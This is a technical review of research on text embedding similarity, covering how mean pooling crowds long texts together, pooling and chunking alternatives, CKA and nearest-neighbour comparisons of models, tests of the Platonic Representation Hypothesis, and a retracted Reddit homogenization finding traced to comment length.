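In a large collection, nearly all of the collapse in cosine distances comes from the averages getting shorter. Gao and colleagues mention this shortening at the end of their proof, as something that speeds up the collapse. It has this effect only if S is above 0. They illustrate the theorem with 100 vectors spread evenly over a sphere, which draw together in the plot as k goes from 2 to 8, mostly by moving towards the center of the sphere. The mean cosine would rise from about 0 to no more than about 0.1, which is far from a narrow cone.

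### Repeated, consecutive and random sentences

If varied content causes the crowding, then lengthening a text without changing its meaning should do little. To measure how much the meaning changes, Gao and colleagues define semantic shift for a text whose sentences have the embeddings e₁, …, e_k:

- Local evolution is the sum of the distances 1 − cos(eᵢ, eᵢ₊₁) between neighboring sentences.
- Dispersion is the mean of the distances 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of sentences.
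- Semantic shift is local evolution multiplied by dispersion.

Only dispersion follows from the theory, because an average does not depend on the order of the sentences. For example, a text might contain five copies of one sentence and five of another, with a cosine of 0.2 between the two. Its semantic shift is 0.36 if the copies come in two blocks and 3.2 if they alternate, but the average is the same. Local evolution is also a sum, so semantic shift grows with the number of sentences even if their variety stays the same. For sentences with mutual cosines of 0.5, it is 2.25 for ten sentences and 4.75 for twenty. Semantic shift can therefore be compared fairly with length only between texts with the same number of sentences.

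The main experiment does make such comparisons. Gao and colleagues split a corpus into sentences and built texts of two, five and ten sentences by repeating each sentence, joining it to the sentences that follow it, or joining it to random sentences from the corpus. They did this for scientific abstracts and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and embedded the results with bge-large, e5-large and all-mpnet.

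Mean pairwise distance fell in every case as the texts got longer. It fell least with repeated sentences, more with consecutive ones and most with random ones. Semantic shift followed the same order, and it is zero by definition for repeated sentences. In *Alice*, the amounts of semantic shift for consecutive and random sentences were closer, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the story's changes of topic.

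Averaging predicts this order, because random sentences have a w no higher than b, consecutive sentences have a higher w, and repeated sentences have a w of 1. The texts in the three patterns also have about the same average length, so length cannot explain the differences. This is the best evidence that the content of a long text matters as well as its length.

Averaging does not explain why repetition lowers the distance. For the scientific abstracts under bge-large, repetition lowered it about a third as much as random sentences did, even though repetition does not change the meaning. This crowding must come from inside the encoder, for instance from token positions or special tokens. Gao and colleagues describe the effect as mild, but it means pooling and semantic shift are not the whole cause.

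### Does the crowding damage search?

Gao and colleagues also argue that crowding harms search only when changes of meaning within the texts cause the crowding. They used 1,000 sentences as queries and found each one's nearest neighbors among the original sentences. They then searched the longer texts, treating each text as the sentence it starts with, and counted how many of the same neighbors came back.

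Repetition left the nearest neighbor unchanged for 98% to 100% of queries. With bge-large and the scientific abstracts, joining two consecutive sentences lowered that share to about 72%, and joining ten lowered it to 42%. With random sentences, it fell to 72% for two and 57% for ten. The overlap among the five nearest neighbors fell further, to 28% for ten consecutive sentences.

The test that produced these drops has a flaw that affects only the consecutive and random patterns. When every text holds ten consecutive sentences, the twentieth sentence of the corpus appears in the ten texts that start at sentences 11 to 20, but the test counts only the one that starts with it. In the random pattern, each sentence also appears in ten texts on average. A search that always returned a text containing the query, chosen at random from all such texts, would score 50% for texts of two sentences and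 10% for texts of ten. The reported scores are higher, perhaps because encoders give more weight to the beginning of a text. They are compatible with a search that nearly always finds a text containing the query.

The flaw may also explain a result that contradicts Gao and colleagues' conclusion that random sentences always do the most damage. For bge-large and the abstracts, the nearest neighbor survived more often with ten random sentences (57%) than with ten consecutive ones (42%), even though the random sentences caused more crowding. Neighboring texts in the consecutive pattern are hard to tell apart because they share nine of their ten sentences, while two random texts that contain the query usually share nothing else.

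Crowding is even less informative when compared across encoders, because the mean pairwise distance depends more on the encoder than on the texts. Gao and colleagues measured this distance between single sentences for five encoders on five corpora. It varied by 0.55 to 0.65 across encoders on any one corpus, but by only 0.06 to 0.20 across corpora for any one encoder. They also claim that encoders with very different distances are broadly comparable in practice, but they give no task scores, so the claim is weak evidence that crowding is harmless.

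### What the average leaves out

Mean pooling keeps the center of a text's cloud of token embeddings and discards its shape. Two texts with different clouds could therefore get nearly the same embedding. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measure how often this happens. For a pair of texts, scaled so that each average has length 1, their score is

(1 − d_μ) · d_Σ

Here d_μ is (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine between the two averages, so it is 0 when they coincide. The second term, d_Σ, is a distance between the covariance matrices of the two clouds, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score is high when the averages nearly coincide but the clouds have different shapes.

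Hara and colleagues computed the score for all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 Wikipedia texts. They compared pretrained models with encoders made from those models by contrastive training, including one encoder they trained themselves.

| Pretrained model | Score | Encoders made from it |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.396 | SimCSE 0.193, E5-base 0.029, GTE-base 0.018 |
| MiniLM | 0.242 | all-MiniLM-L12-v2 0.313, E5-small 0.099, GTE-small 0.055 |
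| MPNet | 0.117 | all-mpnet-base-v2 0.100 |
| nomic-bert-2048 | 0.139 | nomic-embed-text-v1.5 0.122 |

For one pair, a sentence about a Virginia Woolf novel and a sentence about the birth of a man named Ghiz, the score was 0.618 with BERT and 0.024 with GTE-base. Contrastive training lowered the average score in seven of the eight encoders. The exception was all-MiniLM-L12-v2, which had a higher average than the model it came from, both on these sentences and on passages from web search. On the web search passages, nomic-embed-text-v1.5 also had a slightly higher average than its starting model.

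The differences in score come mostly from the token clouds (d_Σ) rather than the averages (d_μ). BERT's score is 22 times that of GTE-base, but 1 − d_μ can account for at most a factor of 2, because it lies between 0.5 and 1 unless unrelated texts point in opposite directions. The rest must come from d_Σ, which is small whenever the tokens of each text lie close to their average. If all the tokens have the same length and a mean cosine of 0.9 with one another, d_Σ can be at most about 0.06. Consistent with this, direct measurements show that the token embeddings of a text are much closer together in the last layers of GTE-base than in those of BERT.

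A low score is therefore ambiguous, because an encoder scores 0 both if it stores everything useful in the average and if it gives every token of every text the same vector. Task results help separate these cases. Across the twelve models, the score had a rank correlation of −0.678 with performance on MTEB, a benchmark of 41 embedding tasks. But four of the twelve are pretrained models that were never trained to produce text embeddings, and they may account for much of the correlation. The spread of the tokens alone correlated almost as well, at −0.622, and twelve models are too few to show which correlation is stronger.

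Even so, the results complicate the account that blames attention for length collapse, because the encoders whose tokens agree most tend to be the better ones. That account holds that attention makes embeddings less useful by filtering out the differences between a text's tokens. Hara and colleagues also found that attention drew tokens together in every layer of both BERT and GTE-base. The two models differed in their skip connections, which in some later layers of GTE-base restored less of the tokens' original spread. They suggest that contrastive training rewards agreement between tokens, because the training loss depends only on the average of the token vectors, and an average represents each vector well when the vectors are similar.

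The results also weaken the pooling account. If a text's tokens are nearly identical, w is close to 1 and averaging them barely changes any cosine, so pooling in the last step can't be what makes long texts crowd. The mixing must have happened earlier, in the attention layers, which also compute weighted averages. Gao and colleagues allow for this by treating attention as a kind of pooling, but to do so they ignore skip connections, feed-forward networks and the linear maps inside attention. The two explanations are less opposed than they seem, because both rely on averaging, and in both the texts become alike only if their averages already have something in common.

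### Choosing the first, the last or all tokens

Doshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *LMK > CLS*, found that encoders that read out a single token handle long texts worse than encoders that average their token vectors. This counts against averaging as the main reason why encoders handle long texts badly. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT that accepts long inputs, on web search passages of at most 512 tokens, varying only the pooling. They also tried their own method, landmark pooling, which inserts a special token after every stretch of text, for example every 32 tokens, and averages only the vectors of these special tokens.

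The table gives average retrieval scores in percent. The long-text average covers long documents, program code and the LongEmbed benchmark.

| Pooling | Short texts | Long texts | LongEmbed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 45.2 | 37.2 | 43.3 |
| Mean of all tokens | 44.3 | 44.9 | 62.7 |
| Mean of every 64th token | 41.7 | 33.4 | 44.8 |
| Landmark tokens | 46.1 | 48.1 | 62.4 |

First-token pooling was slightly better than mean pooling on short texts and much worse on long ones. Doshi and colleagues attribute this to the first token's distance from most of a long text. ModernBERT rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which tends to weaken attention between distant tokens. In a related multilingual model, they found that the first token's attention in the last layer concentrated on the beginning of long documents.

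Training on longer texts solved only part of the problem. Raising the multilingual model's training length from 512 to 8,192 tokens improved first-token pooling from 31.7 to 49.1 on documents like those in the training data, about level with landmark pooling at 49.6. On LongEmbed, however, it reached only 56.2, compared with 71.3 for landmark pooling. These experiments measured search quality, not crowding, so they don't show which kind of pooling makes the embeddings of long texts more alike. But they make it unlikely that averaging is the main reason search over long texts fails.

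*Hierarchical Token Prepending* compares mean pooling with last-token pooling in left-to-right models not trained for embedding. With Mistral-7B, mean pooling scored 42.1 on the SciFact search test and last-token pooling scored 0.35. The paper supports mean pooling with a theorem that sets an upper limit on how strongly each input token can influence the embedding. For last-token pooling, the limit is proportional to the input token's share in the last token's final vector. For mean pooling, it is proportional to the input token's average share across the final vectors of all tokens.

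The theorem supports mean pooling less clearly than the paper suggests. The limits for all the tokens add up to the same total under mean and last-token pooling, and only their distribution differs. Suppose a model has one layer, in which every token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. For a text of 100 tokens, last-token pooling gives each token a 1% share, while mean pooling gives the first token 5.2% and the last 0.01%. Mistral's poor score with last-token pooling more likely reflects its training, which used the last token's vector to predict the next word rather than to summarize the text.

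Results from trained models support this reading, because the better choice varies with the training:

- *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) tested both on two classification tasks. The mean was ahead by 0.011 on one and the last token by 0.015 on the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *Text2Token* (2025), which trains a model's text embedding to predict suitable tokens, got better results with the last token. An earlier method, LLM2Vec, did better with the mean. It lets every token attend to the whole text.
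- *M3DR* (2025) trained a model to search images of document pages. The last token scored 49.3 and the mean 35.9.

### Selecting, splitting and keeping several vectors

One remedy keeps the average but leaves out tokens that carry little information. *Selecting What Matters* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides a document into chunks of whole sentences and adds a short request for a summary after each chunk. The model's attention from the end of this request shows which tokens it draws on. Only tokens whose highest attention weight exceeds the even share by a set factor go into the average. An attention mask keeps the added requests from affecting the document's own tokens.

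On five collections of long documents, cut to 8,192 tokens, this raised the average search score from 32.4 to 39.2 with Mistral and from 31.3 to 40.6 with Llama. When the documents were cut to 512 tokens, the gains were 2.7 and 5.0 points. The larger gains on longer inputs fit the idea that averaging dilutes the important parts. But both models were general language models without embedding training, so they had more room for improvement than a trained encoder would.

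Splitting a long text into pieces and embedding each one separately should also reduce crowding, according to the averaging formula, because it lowers m and, if the cuts fall between topics, raises w. With b = 0.2, ten-sentence texts with w = 0.35 have a cosine of 0.48, while three-sentence pieces with w = 0.5 have a cosine of 0.30.

Gao and colleagues use semantic shift to decide where to cut. Their splitter adds sentences to a piece until the next one would push its semantic shift above a threshold set for each document. They compared it with cutting after a fixed number of sentences and with a common method that cuts wherever neighboring sentences differ most. The test was how well the cuts matched paragraph breaks, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cuts that are right with the share of breaks found. For pieces of about three sentences, the scores were:

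| Splitter | Scientific abstracts | Short essays |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of sentences | 0.250 | 0.296 |
| Largest differences between neighbors | 0.207 | 0.342 |
| Semantic shift | 0.473 | 0.434 |

The advantage shrank for longer pieces. With about seven sentences per piece, semantic shift scored 0.248 on the abstracts and fixed cuts scored 0.187. Semantic shift also produced pieces of much more even size than the method based on neighbors, as expected, because the measure grows with every added sentence and so acts partly as a length limit. Gao and colleagues did not test whether the pieces improve search, which is the purpose of splitting.

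The most thorough remedy is to skip pooling. Hara and colleagues describe ColBERT, a search method from 2020 that keeps a vector for every token. It matches each query token with the most similar document token and combines these similarities into one score. A relevant sentence can then count in full, however much other text surrounds it. This takes more storage, since a document of 500 tokens needs 500 vectors. Hara and colleagues add that encoders with mean pooling achieve competitive results with far less computation.

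Taking the best match has its own length effect, because a longer document has more chances to match well by accident. If the cosines between a query vector and unrelated document vectors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of ten averages 0.35 and the highest of a hundred averages 0.45.

Landmark tokens could be a compromise, giving one vector for each stretch of text. Doshi and colleagues found that each vector keeps much of the content of its own stretch. In documents of about 250 stretches, they embedded each stretch separately and looked for its landmark. The right one was among the ten closest in at least 58% of cases. But a model needs training to use such tokens. When they inserted extra [CLS] tokens into a model trained with only one and averaged their vectors, the model's score on long texts fell from 37.2 to 28.1.

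## Comparing layers and models by similarity, 2019 to 2026

Researchers also use similarity to study models themselves. They run the same texts through two models, or take the activations (the vectors inside the network) from two layers of one model, and measure how alike the two sets of vectors are. The simplest measure is the cosine between a text's vector in one layer and its vector in the other. This makes sense only if both layers use the same coordinates, as neighboring transformer layers roughly do because of their skip connections. Separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, so researchers compare how each model arranges the texts relative to one another. They have three common ways of doing this:

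- Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, tabulates the similarity of every pair of texts in each model and then correlates the two tables.
- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of dot products, computed after centering.
- Nearest-neighbor overlap finds the k texts closest to each text in each model and computes the share that the two models have in common.

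Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for neural networks. Let X hold one model's vectors, one row per text, with the average row subtracted, and let Y hold the other model's vectors in the same form. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The top adds up the squared covariances between every coordinate of one model and every coordinate of the other. Equivalently, CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables of dot products, with each table treated as one long vector. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating all of a model's vectors together or stretching them equally does not change it.

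### What a shared direction does

Suppose two layers represent four texts like this:

| Text | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (3, −1) |
| 3 | (3, −1) | (3, 1) |
| 4 | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

The layers group the texts in unrelated ways. Layer A groups text 1 with text 2, while layer B groups it with text 3. Yet the cosines between each text's two vectors are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 1, and average 0.9. Centering removes the 3s, and the cosines become 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average 0.

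CKA gives 0 for these layers but would give 0.988 without the centering step. RSA gives −0.5 with or without centering, because a correlation already subtracts each table's average. The overlap of single nearest neighbors is 0 either way. A shared direction therefore need not affect RSA or neighbor overlap if it makes up the same proportion of every text's vector.

Real layers can be as lopsided as the example above. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the vectors of each distinct token in GPT-2. The distance of these averages from their common center was about 0.8 times the center's distance from the origin in early and middle layers, and about 0.3 times in the last layer. The ratio in the example is a third.

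### Dominant directions and unequal lengths

A high-variance direction can dominate CKA even after centering. Suppose each model has one direction with a variance of 9 and nine directions with a variance of 1 each, so the strong direction holds half the variance. If the models agree perfectly on the strong direction and not at all on the others, CKA is 81/90, or 0.9. In the reverse case, it is 0.1. RSA gives the same two values for a large collection of texts if its tables contain dot products. Neighbor overlap has no such simple formula, but a direction that accounts for most of the distance between texts also largely determines which texts are neighbors.

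Kornblith and colleagues chose this weighting because they found that networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components, which a measure that ignored the size of directions would miss. Such a measure would also give the same score to every representation with at least as many independent dimensions as there are examples. Their argument is weaker for language models, where rogue dimensions can be very large but have little effect on predictions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that CKA and neighbor-based measures can rank models differently, using the language model BLOOM-560M as its example.

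Differences in text length can distort all of these measures if the shared part makes up more of the vector for long texts than for short ones. If every vector has length 1, the shared part of text i's vector has length gᵢ, and the individual parts are perpendicular to one another, then the cosine of texts i and j is gᵢgⱼ. If g is 0.8 for short texts and 0.95 for long ones, the cosine is 0.64 for two short texts, 0.76 for a short and a long text, and 0.90 for two long texts.

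If this holds in two models, RSA gives a correlation of 1, even though their embeddings have nothing in common except which texts are long. If g keeps rising with length, every text's nearest neighbors are the longest texts in the collection, which are the same in both models. Centering helps only partly, because subtracting the average shared part leaves long texts on one side of the center and short texts on the other, and CKA counts this split as similarity. In real embeddings, the individual parts also differ in content, so the effect would be weaker than in this extreme case.

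### Alternatives to cosine

Similarity scores depend on the measure used to compare two vectors. Parupudi compared nineteen measures on nineteen encoders, using short texts labelled for similarity, paraphrase or entailment. To predict when cosine will do badly, Parupudi proposed using the share of the total variance held by the coordinate with the most variance. Parupudi classed the nine encoders with a share above 0.01 as anisotropic. The table gives the average change in rank correlation with the reference labels when another measure replaces cosine.

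| Measure | Nine anisotropic encoders | Ten evenly spread encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of the coordinates | +0.053 | 0.000 |
| Canberra distance | +0.051 | −0.004 |
| Bray–Curtis similarity | +0.039 | −0.001 |
| Manhattan distance | +0.028 | −0.001 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.006 | 0.000 |
| Dot product | −0.152 | −0.019 |

The successful measures limit the influence of any one coordinate. Rank correlation replaces each value with its rank within the vector. The vectors (10, 1, 2) and (10, 2, −1) have a cosine of 0.95 but a rank correlation of 0.5, because the 10 counts only as the largest of three values. Manhattan (L1) distance adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. Canberra distance divides each absolute difference by the sum of the two absolute values, so no coordinate can contribute more than 1.

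Cosine averaged 0.324 on the anisotropic encoders, so the best alternative's gain of 0.055 is a relative improvement of about 17%. Across all nineteen encoders, the proposed diagnostic had a linear correlation of 0.95 with this gain (0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case). The random-pair cosine had a correlation of only 0.69 with the gain, which fits the earlier point that a high baseline does not necessarily make a ranking worse.

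Parupudi then projected out the ten leading principal directions. On the anisotropic encoders, this removed 87% of the alternatives' advantage over cosine and raised cosine's score to 0.417. The best alternatives had scored about 0.38 on the unmodified embeddings, so removing these directions worked better than replacing cosine. On the encoders with evenly spread embeddings, the same step lowered cosine's score by 0.014, presumably because the leading directions there carry meaning.

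Removing ten random directions reduced the advantage by only 10%, so the number of directions removed is not what matters. However, this test does not control for the amount of variance removed, because ten random directions out of 768 hold only about 1.3% of the variance on average.

The cutoff of 0.01 is less well supported than the diagnostic. No encoder had a share between 0.005 and 0.015, so the data don't determine where in that range the cutoff belongs. A fixed cutoff is also more lenient for wide models, because an even split would give each coordinate a share of 0.0013 in a model with 768 dimensions but only 0.00024 in one with 4,096.

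### Two models with very high baselines

Diera and colleagues asked whether code models arrange programming languages around one central language, as earlier cosine comparisons had suggested. Before interpreting any similarities, they measured the baseline cosine between random pairs. Even in each model's least crowded layer, it was 0.74 for CodeLlama, 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 for StarEncoder.

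Length was a second problem. Solutions to the programming problems averaged 279 characters in Python and 1,705 in Rust. In the uncorrected data, a language's similarity to the English problem descriptions closely followed the average length of its code in CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, where the rank correlation reached 0.88 and 0.96 in absolute value. It never exceeded 0.23 in StarEncoder, which had the highest baseline of the three models, so a high baseline does not by itself imply a strong length effect.

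Diera and colleagues then centered the vectors and kept only solutions of 200 to 800 characters, which reduced the ratio between the longest and shortest average length per language from 6.1 to 1.6. No language was central in all three models. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English, and Java, C, C++ and Go were farthest. The remaining length differences probably don't explain this pattern, because C++ had the shortest code in the matched set and was still far from English. The earlier studies also used other models and measures, so uncentered vectors and unequal lengths may not be the only reasons their conclusions differed.

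Centered similarities can also mislead. Centered vectors sum to zero, so some must point away from others. If eleven languages have the same number of solutions each, and their average vectors are equally long after centering, the mean cosine between those averages is always −0.1. A slightly negative value therefore doesn't mean that two languages are opposites. In some comparisons, centering also reverses a real effect.

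Mamba-130M is a more extreme case and, like ResNet-50, shows crowding without attention. It is not a transformer, and it reads a text by updating a fixed-size state after every token. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, hoped that this state would serve as a ready-made sentence embedding, but the final states of different sentences had a mean cosine of 0.9999, an angle of about 0.8 degrees. In the toy case, this means the shared part is about 100 times as long as the individual part.

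Wagh and Singh also trained a small classifier on the final states to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. It put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class, including the 322 that belonged in the other class. They conclude that the input was effectively constant, so the classifier had nothing to learn from.

Their other results suggest that the states still contained useful information. A classifier given the same kind of state judged the sentiment of film reviews correctly 79.0% of the time, compared with 84.4% for averaged token outputs. Cosines between final states also ranked sentence pairs slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.281, compared with 0.236 for cosines between averaged outputs. The grammar classifier may therefore have failed because the differences between states were too small for it to learn from. Standardizing each coordinate first would test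 this.

Wagh and Singh also argue that the crowding is specific to the raw state, because the averaged outputs of ten unrelated sentences had a mean cosine of only 0.453. But they report 0.9966 for averaged outputs on 1,500 sentence pairs from STS-B. Those pairs are often related, but that hardly explains so large a gap, so averaging the outputs probably does not avoid the problem.

### Concept directions

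A shared offset also affects concept directions, which are vectors that represent a property such as happiness. Adding a concept direction to a model's activations, called steering, pushes the output towards that property. Researchers can find a concept direction by averaging the activations for texts that have the property, but this average also includes the offset that all activations share. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) therefore subtracts the overall mean activation from this average, and reports that steering with the corrected vectors made outputs less toxic.

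Another method needs no centering. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, used pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and averaged the differences between their activations:

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

Subtracting one activation from the other removes any offset c they share, since (h⁺ + c) − (h⁻ + c) = h⁺ − h⁻. The two texts in each pair should be equally long, because otherwise their offsets may differ and part of the difference between the activations will reflect length.

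Zeng and colleagues applied this to models that generate both text and images. The activations for text and images lie in separate regions, so here the offsets hide a similarity instead of creating one. For many concepts, the direction found from text was similar to the one found from images. In the middle layers of the model UniAR, steering images with directions found from text had on average 84% of the effect of steering them with directions found from images. Steering text with directions found from images had 74% of the effect of using directions found from text.

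### How far to trust CKA

CKA passed an important early test. Kornblith and colleagues found that it could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting points, which older measures did less reliably. But a CKA score also needs a baseline, because unrelated representations do not score 0. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average score when one model's texts are shuffled at random:

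chance CKA = √(k_A k_B) / (m − 1)

Here m is the number of texts, and k_A and k_B are the models' effective numbers of dimensions, the same quantity IsoScore uses. In the four-text example, each layer varies in one direction, so the chance level is 1/3. For 1,024 texts, it is about 0.01 if both models have 10 effective dimensions and about 0.1 if both have 100. Two models can therefore get a higher CKA just because they spread their variance more evenly.

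The problem is worst when vectors have many more coordinates than there are texts. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that CKA then approaches 1 even for random, unrelated data. Debiased CKA leaves out each text's dot product with itself, and Shi and colleagues show that its average score under shuffling is then 0. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that most versions of CKA needed about 10,000 images to give stable results.

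A single outlier can also distort CKA. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that started with two identical representations. Moving one example in one copy brought CKA almost to 0 without affecting how well the classes could be separated. For 10,000 texts that vary equally in 100 directions, moving one text far enough lowers CKA to about √100/10,000, or 0.001. Scaling vectors to length 1 limits this effect. Raw token activations are more vulnerable because massive activations give a few tokens enormous vectors. If those tokens are the same in both models, CKA approaches 1 instead.

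*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a mean CKA of 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between models with random weights. It attributes much of the similarity between trained models to their common architecture. The comparison doesn't show how much of it comes from architecture, since training may replace one kind of similarity with another. But because CKA is even higher between untrained models, a high value is no evidence that two models have learned the same thing.

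### Do models converge?

These baselines matter for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. The main evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. The more capable the language model was, the more a caption's nearest neighbors matched those of its image in an image model.

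Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger models can score higher by chance. They have wider vectors, which can raise CKA's chance level, and more layers. Studies usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and the best of many chance scores is higher than the best of a few. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the pairing of images and captions repeatedly and found the best layer pair each time. They took the 95th percentile of these scores as a threshold τ and converted the observed score s to

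(s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

The correlation between CKA and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbor overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbors but not on the distances between them, although the CKA correlation weakened rather than disappeared.

Shi and colleagues found that this correction can wrongly subtract one layer's chance level from another layer's score, because the layer with the highest chance level may not be the layer that matches best. They tested four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and CKA with image models, using the best pair of layers.

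| Language models | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With debiased CKA, the same correction changed these correlations by at most 0.06. The trend in corrected CKA also kept its direction in all four families when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best pair. Convergence in overall geometry therefore remains possible, but the evidence is thin because the comparison included only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA.

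The trends also depend on how researchers treat extreme values. Huh and colleagues clipped them before comparing vectors. With clipping, the correlation between BLOOMZ model size and similarity in the middle layers was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap. When Shi and colleagues only scaled the vectors to length 1, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. Rogue dimensions are a likely reason for the reversal, since clipping limits their extreme values. They evidently affect neighbor overlap too, even though it held up after the chance correction.

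Image and language models also agree on neighbors much more coarsely than the early results suggested. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) looked for each item's ten nearest neighbors in increasingly large collections. The overlap between an image model's neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. In a large collection, the image model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

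Although the overlap fell, it grew relative to chance, which would produce an overlap of about 0.01 in the small collection and less than one in a million in the large one. Shi and colleagues explain that ten neighbors cover a much smaller region in a larger collection, which makes the test stricter. When they enlarged a collection from 256 to 16,384 items, the overlap between copies of Pythia-410M trained from different random starting points hardly changed, while the overlap between image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Image and language models agree on broad categories but much less on detail, as Koepke and colleagues concluded.

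*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) used minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all items, to look for agreement on a larger scale. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by an image model and a language model join an item to its nearest neighbor, so the trees add little evidence beyond neighbor overlap.

Shuffling does not correct for text length, because it breaks the match in length along with the match in meaning. Two models whose embeddings have only text length in common would still score above chance. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data require restricted shuffles, and shuffling only among texts of similar length would be one such restriction. The problem matters most when comparing two language models on the same texts. It matters less when comparing images with captions, because an image has no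 text length.

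## Text length mistaken for converging opinion, 2022 to 2026

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have asked whether people's writing is becoming more uniform. Many measure uniformity by the mean cosine between the embeddings of all pairs of texts in a collection. This measure gives one number per forum per month, takes little compute even for millions of texts, and can detect when two texts make the same point in different words. For example, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) analyzed 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Reviews written entirely by AI had a mean cosine of 0.486 with one another, compared with 0.467 for the rest. Text length can shift the cosine by as much as this, so such a small difference is meaningful only if length and other properties of the texts don't explain it.

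### A break that followed the length of comments

In August 2026, Fengming Liu of the University of Chicago reported that conservative Reddit users had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, while progressive users had not. The finding held up under several statistical methods, but Liu withdrew it three months later in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026).

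Liu used 6.06 million comments posted from 2019 to 2025 in two forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. Users can attach a political label to their name, and Liu used these labels to sort them into left and right. For each group and month, Liu embedded 1,000 comments by mean pooling with DeBERTa-v3, a language model not trained for sentence similarity, and calculated their mean cosine similarity. Among right-leaning users in r/AskConservatives, it drifted downwards until late 2022 and then jumped 0.0081 above the earlier trend. It changed far less among left-leaning users in r/AskALiberal.

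The right-leaning users' comments had also become shorter, dropping from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then staying at about that length. DeBERTa gives shorter texts lower cosine similarities, so the drop in length looked like growing diversity.

The apparent break came from the end of this decline. Liu used an interrupted time series, which fits one straight line to the months before December 2022 and another to the months after, then measures the gap between them at that date. Suppose a measure falls steadily from 8 to 0 during 2019 and 2020, then stays at 0. The best straight line through 2019 to 2022 runs from 6 down to −2. The line through the later months is flat at 0, so the method shows an upward jump of 2 in December 2022, although the measure had not changed for two years.

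Starting the series in 2021, after the steepest decline, should therefore weaken the result. When Liu and Shu did this in their reanalysis, the difference between the two groups' jumps fell from 3.26 to 1.03 standard deviations of the monthly values and was no longer significant.

The original paper also contained a warning, since about half of the 2,377 cutoff dates Liu tried gave a larger jump than ChatGPT's release did. Liu now argues that trying many dates should have been the main test, because it shows how large a jump an arbitrary date produces.

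### The same comments at different lengths

Liu and Shu first measured how strongly length affects the cosine. They took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so that the authors and topics stayed the same at every length. They embedded these excerpts with DeBERTa and with two encoders trained for sentence similarity, BGE and all-mpnet-base (mpnet).

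With DeBERTa, the mean cosine rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times the size of the reported break. With BGE, which is trained for sentence similarity, it rose more, from 0.452 to 0.612, so such training does not by itself remove the length effect. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady trend.

The experiment shows that text length can change the measure, but not that length caused the break. The experiment increased length from 10 words to 150, a far larger change than the one in Reddit texts.

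### The length-only placebo

To estimate how much of the finding length could explain, Liu and Shu built an artificial series that kept the lengths of the comments and discarded everything else:

1. Sort the comments from all groups and months into narrow bands by word count. The longest comments in a band have about 1.4 times as many words as the shortest.
2. For each group and month, replace every comment with a random one from the same band, whoever wrote it and whenever.
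3. Compute the mean cosine of the replacements.
4. Run the original statistical analysis on the resulting series.
5. Repeat the procedure 50 times and average the results.

The replacements are unrelated to the group or month they stand for, so any break in the placebo series must come from length or from something correlated with length. The method only reshuffles existing embeddings, so it needs no new ones.

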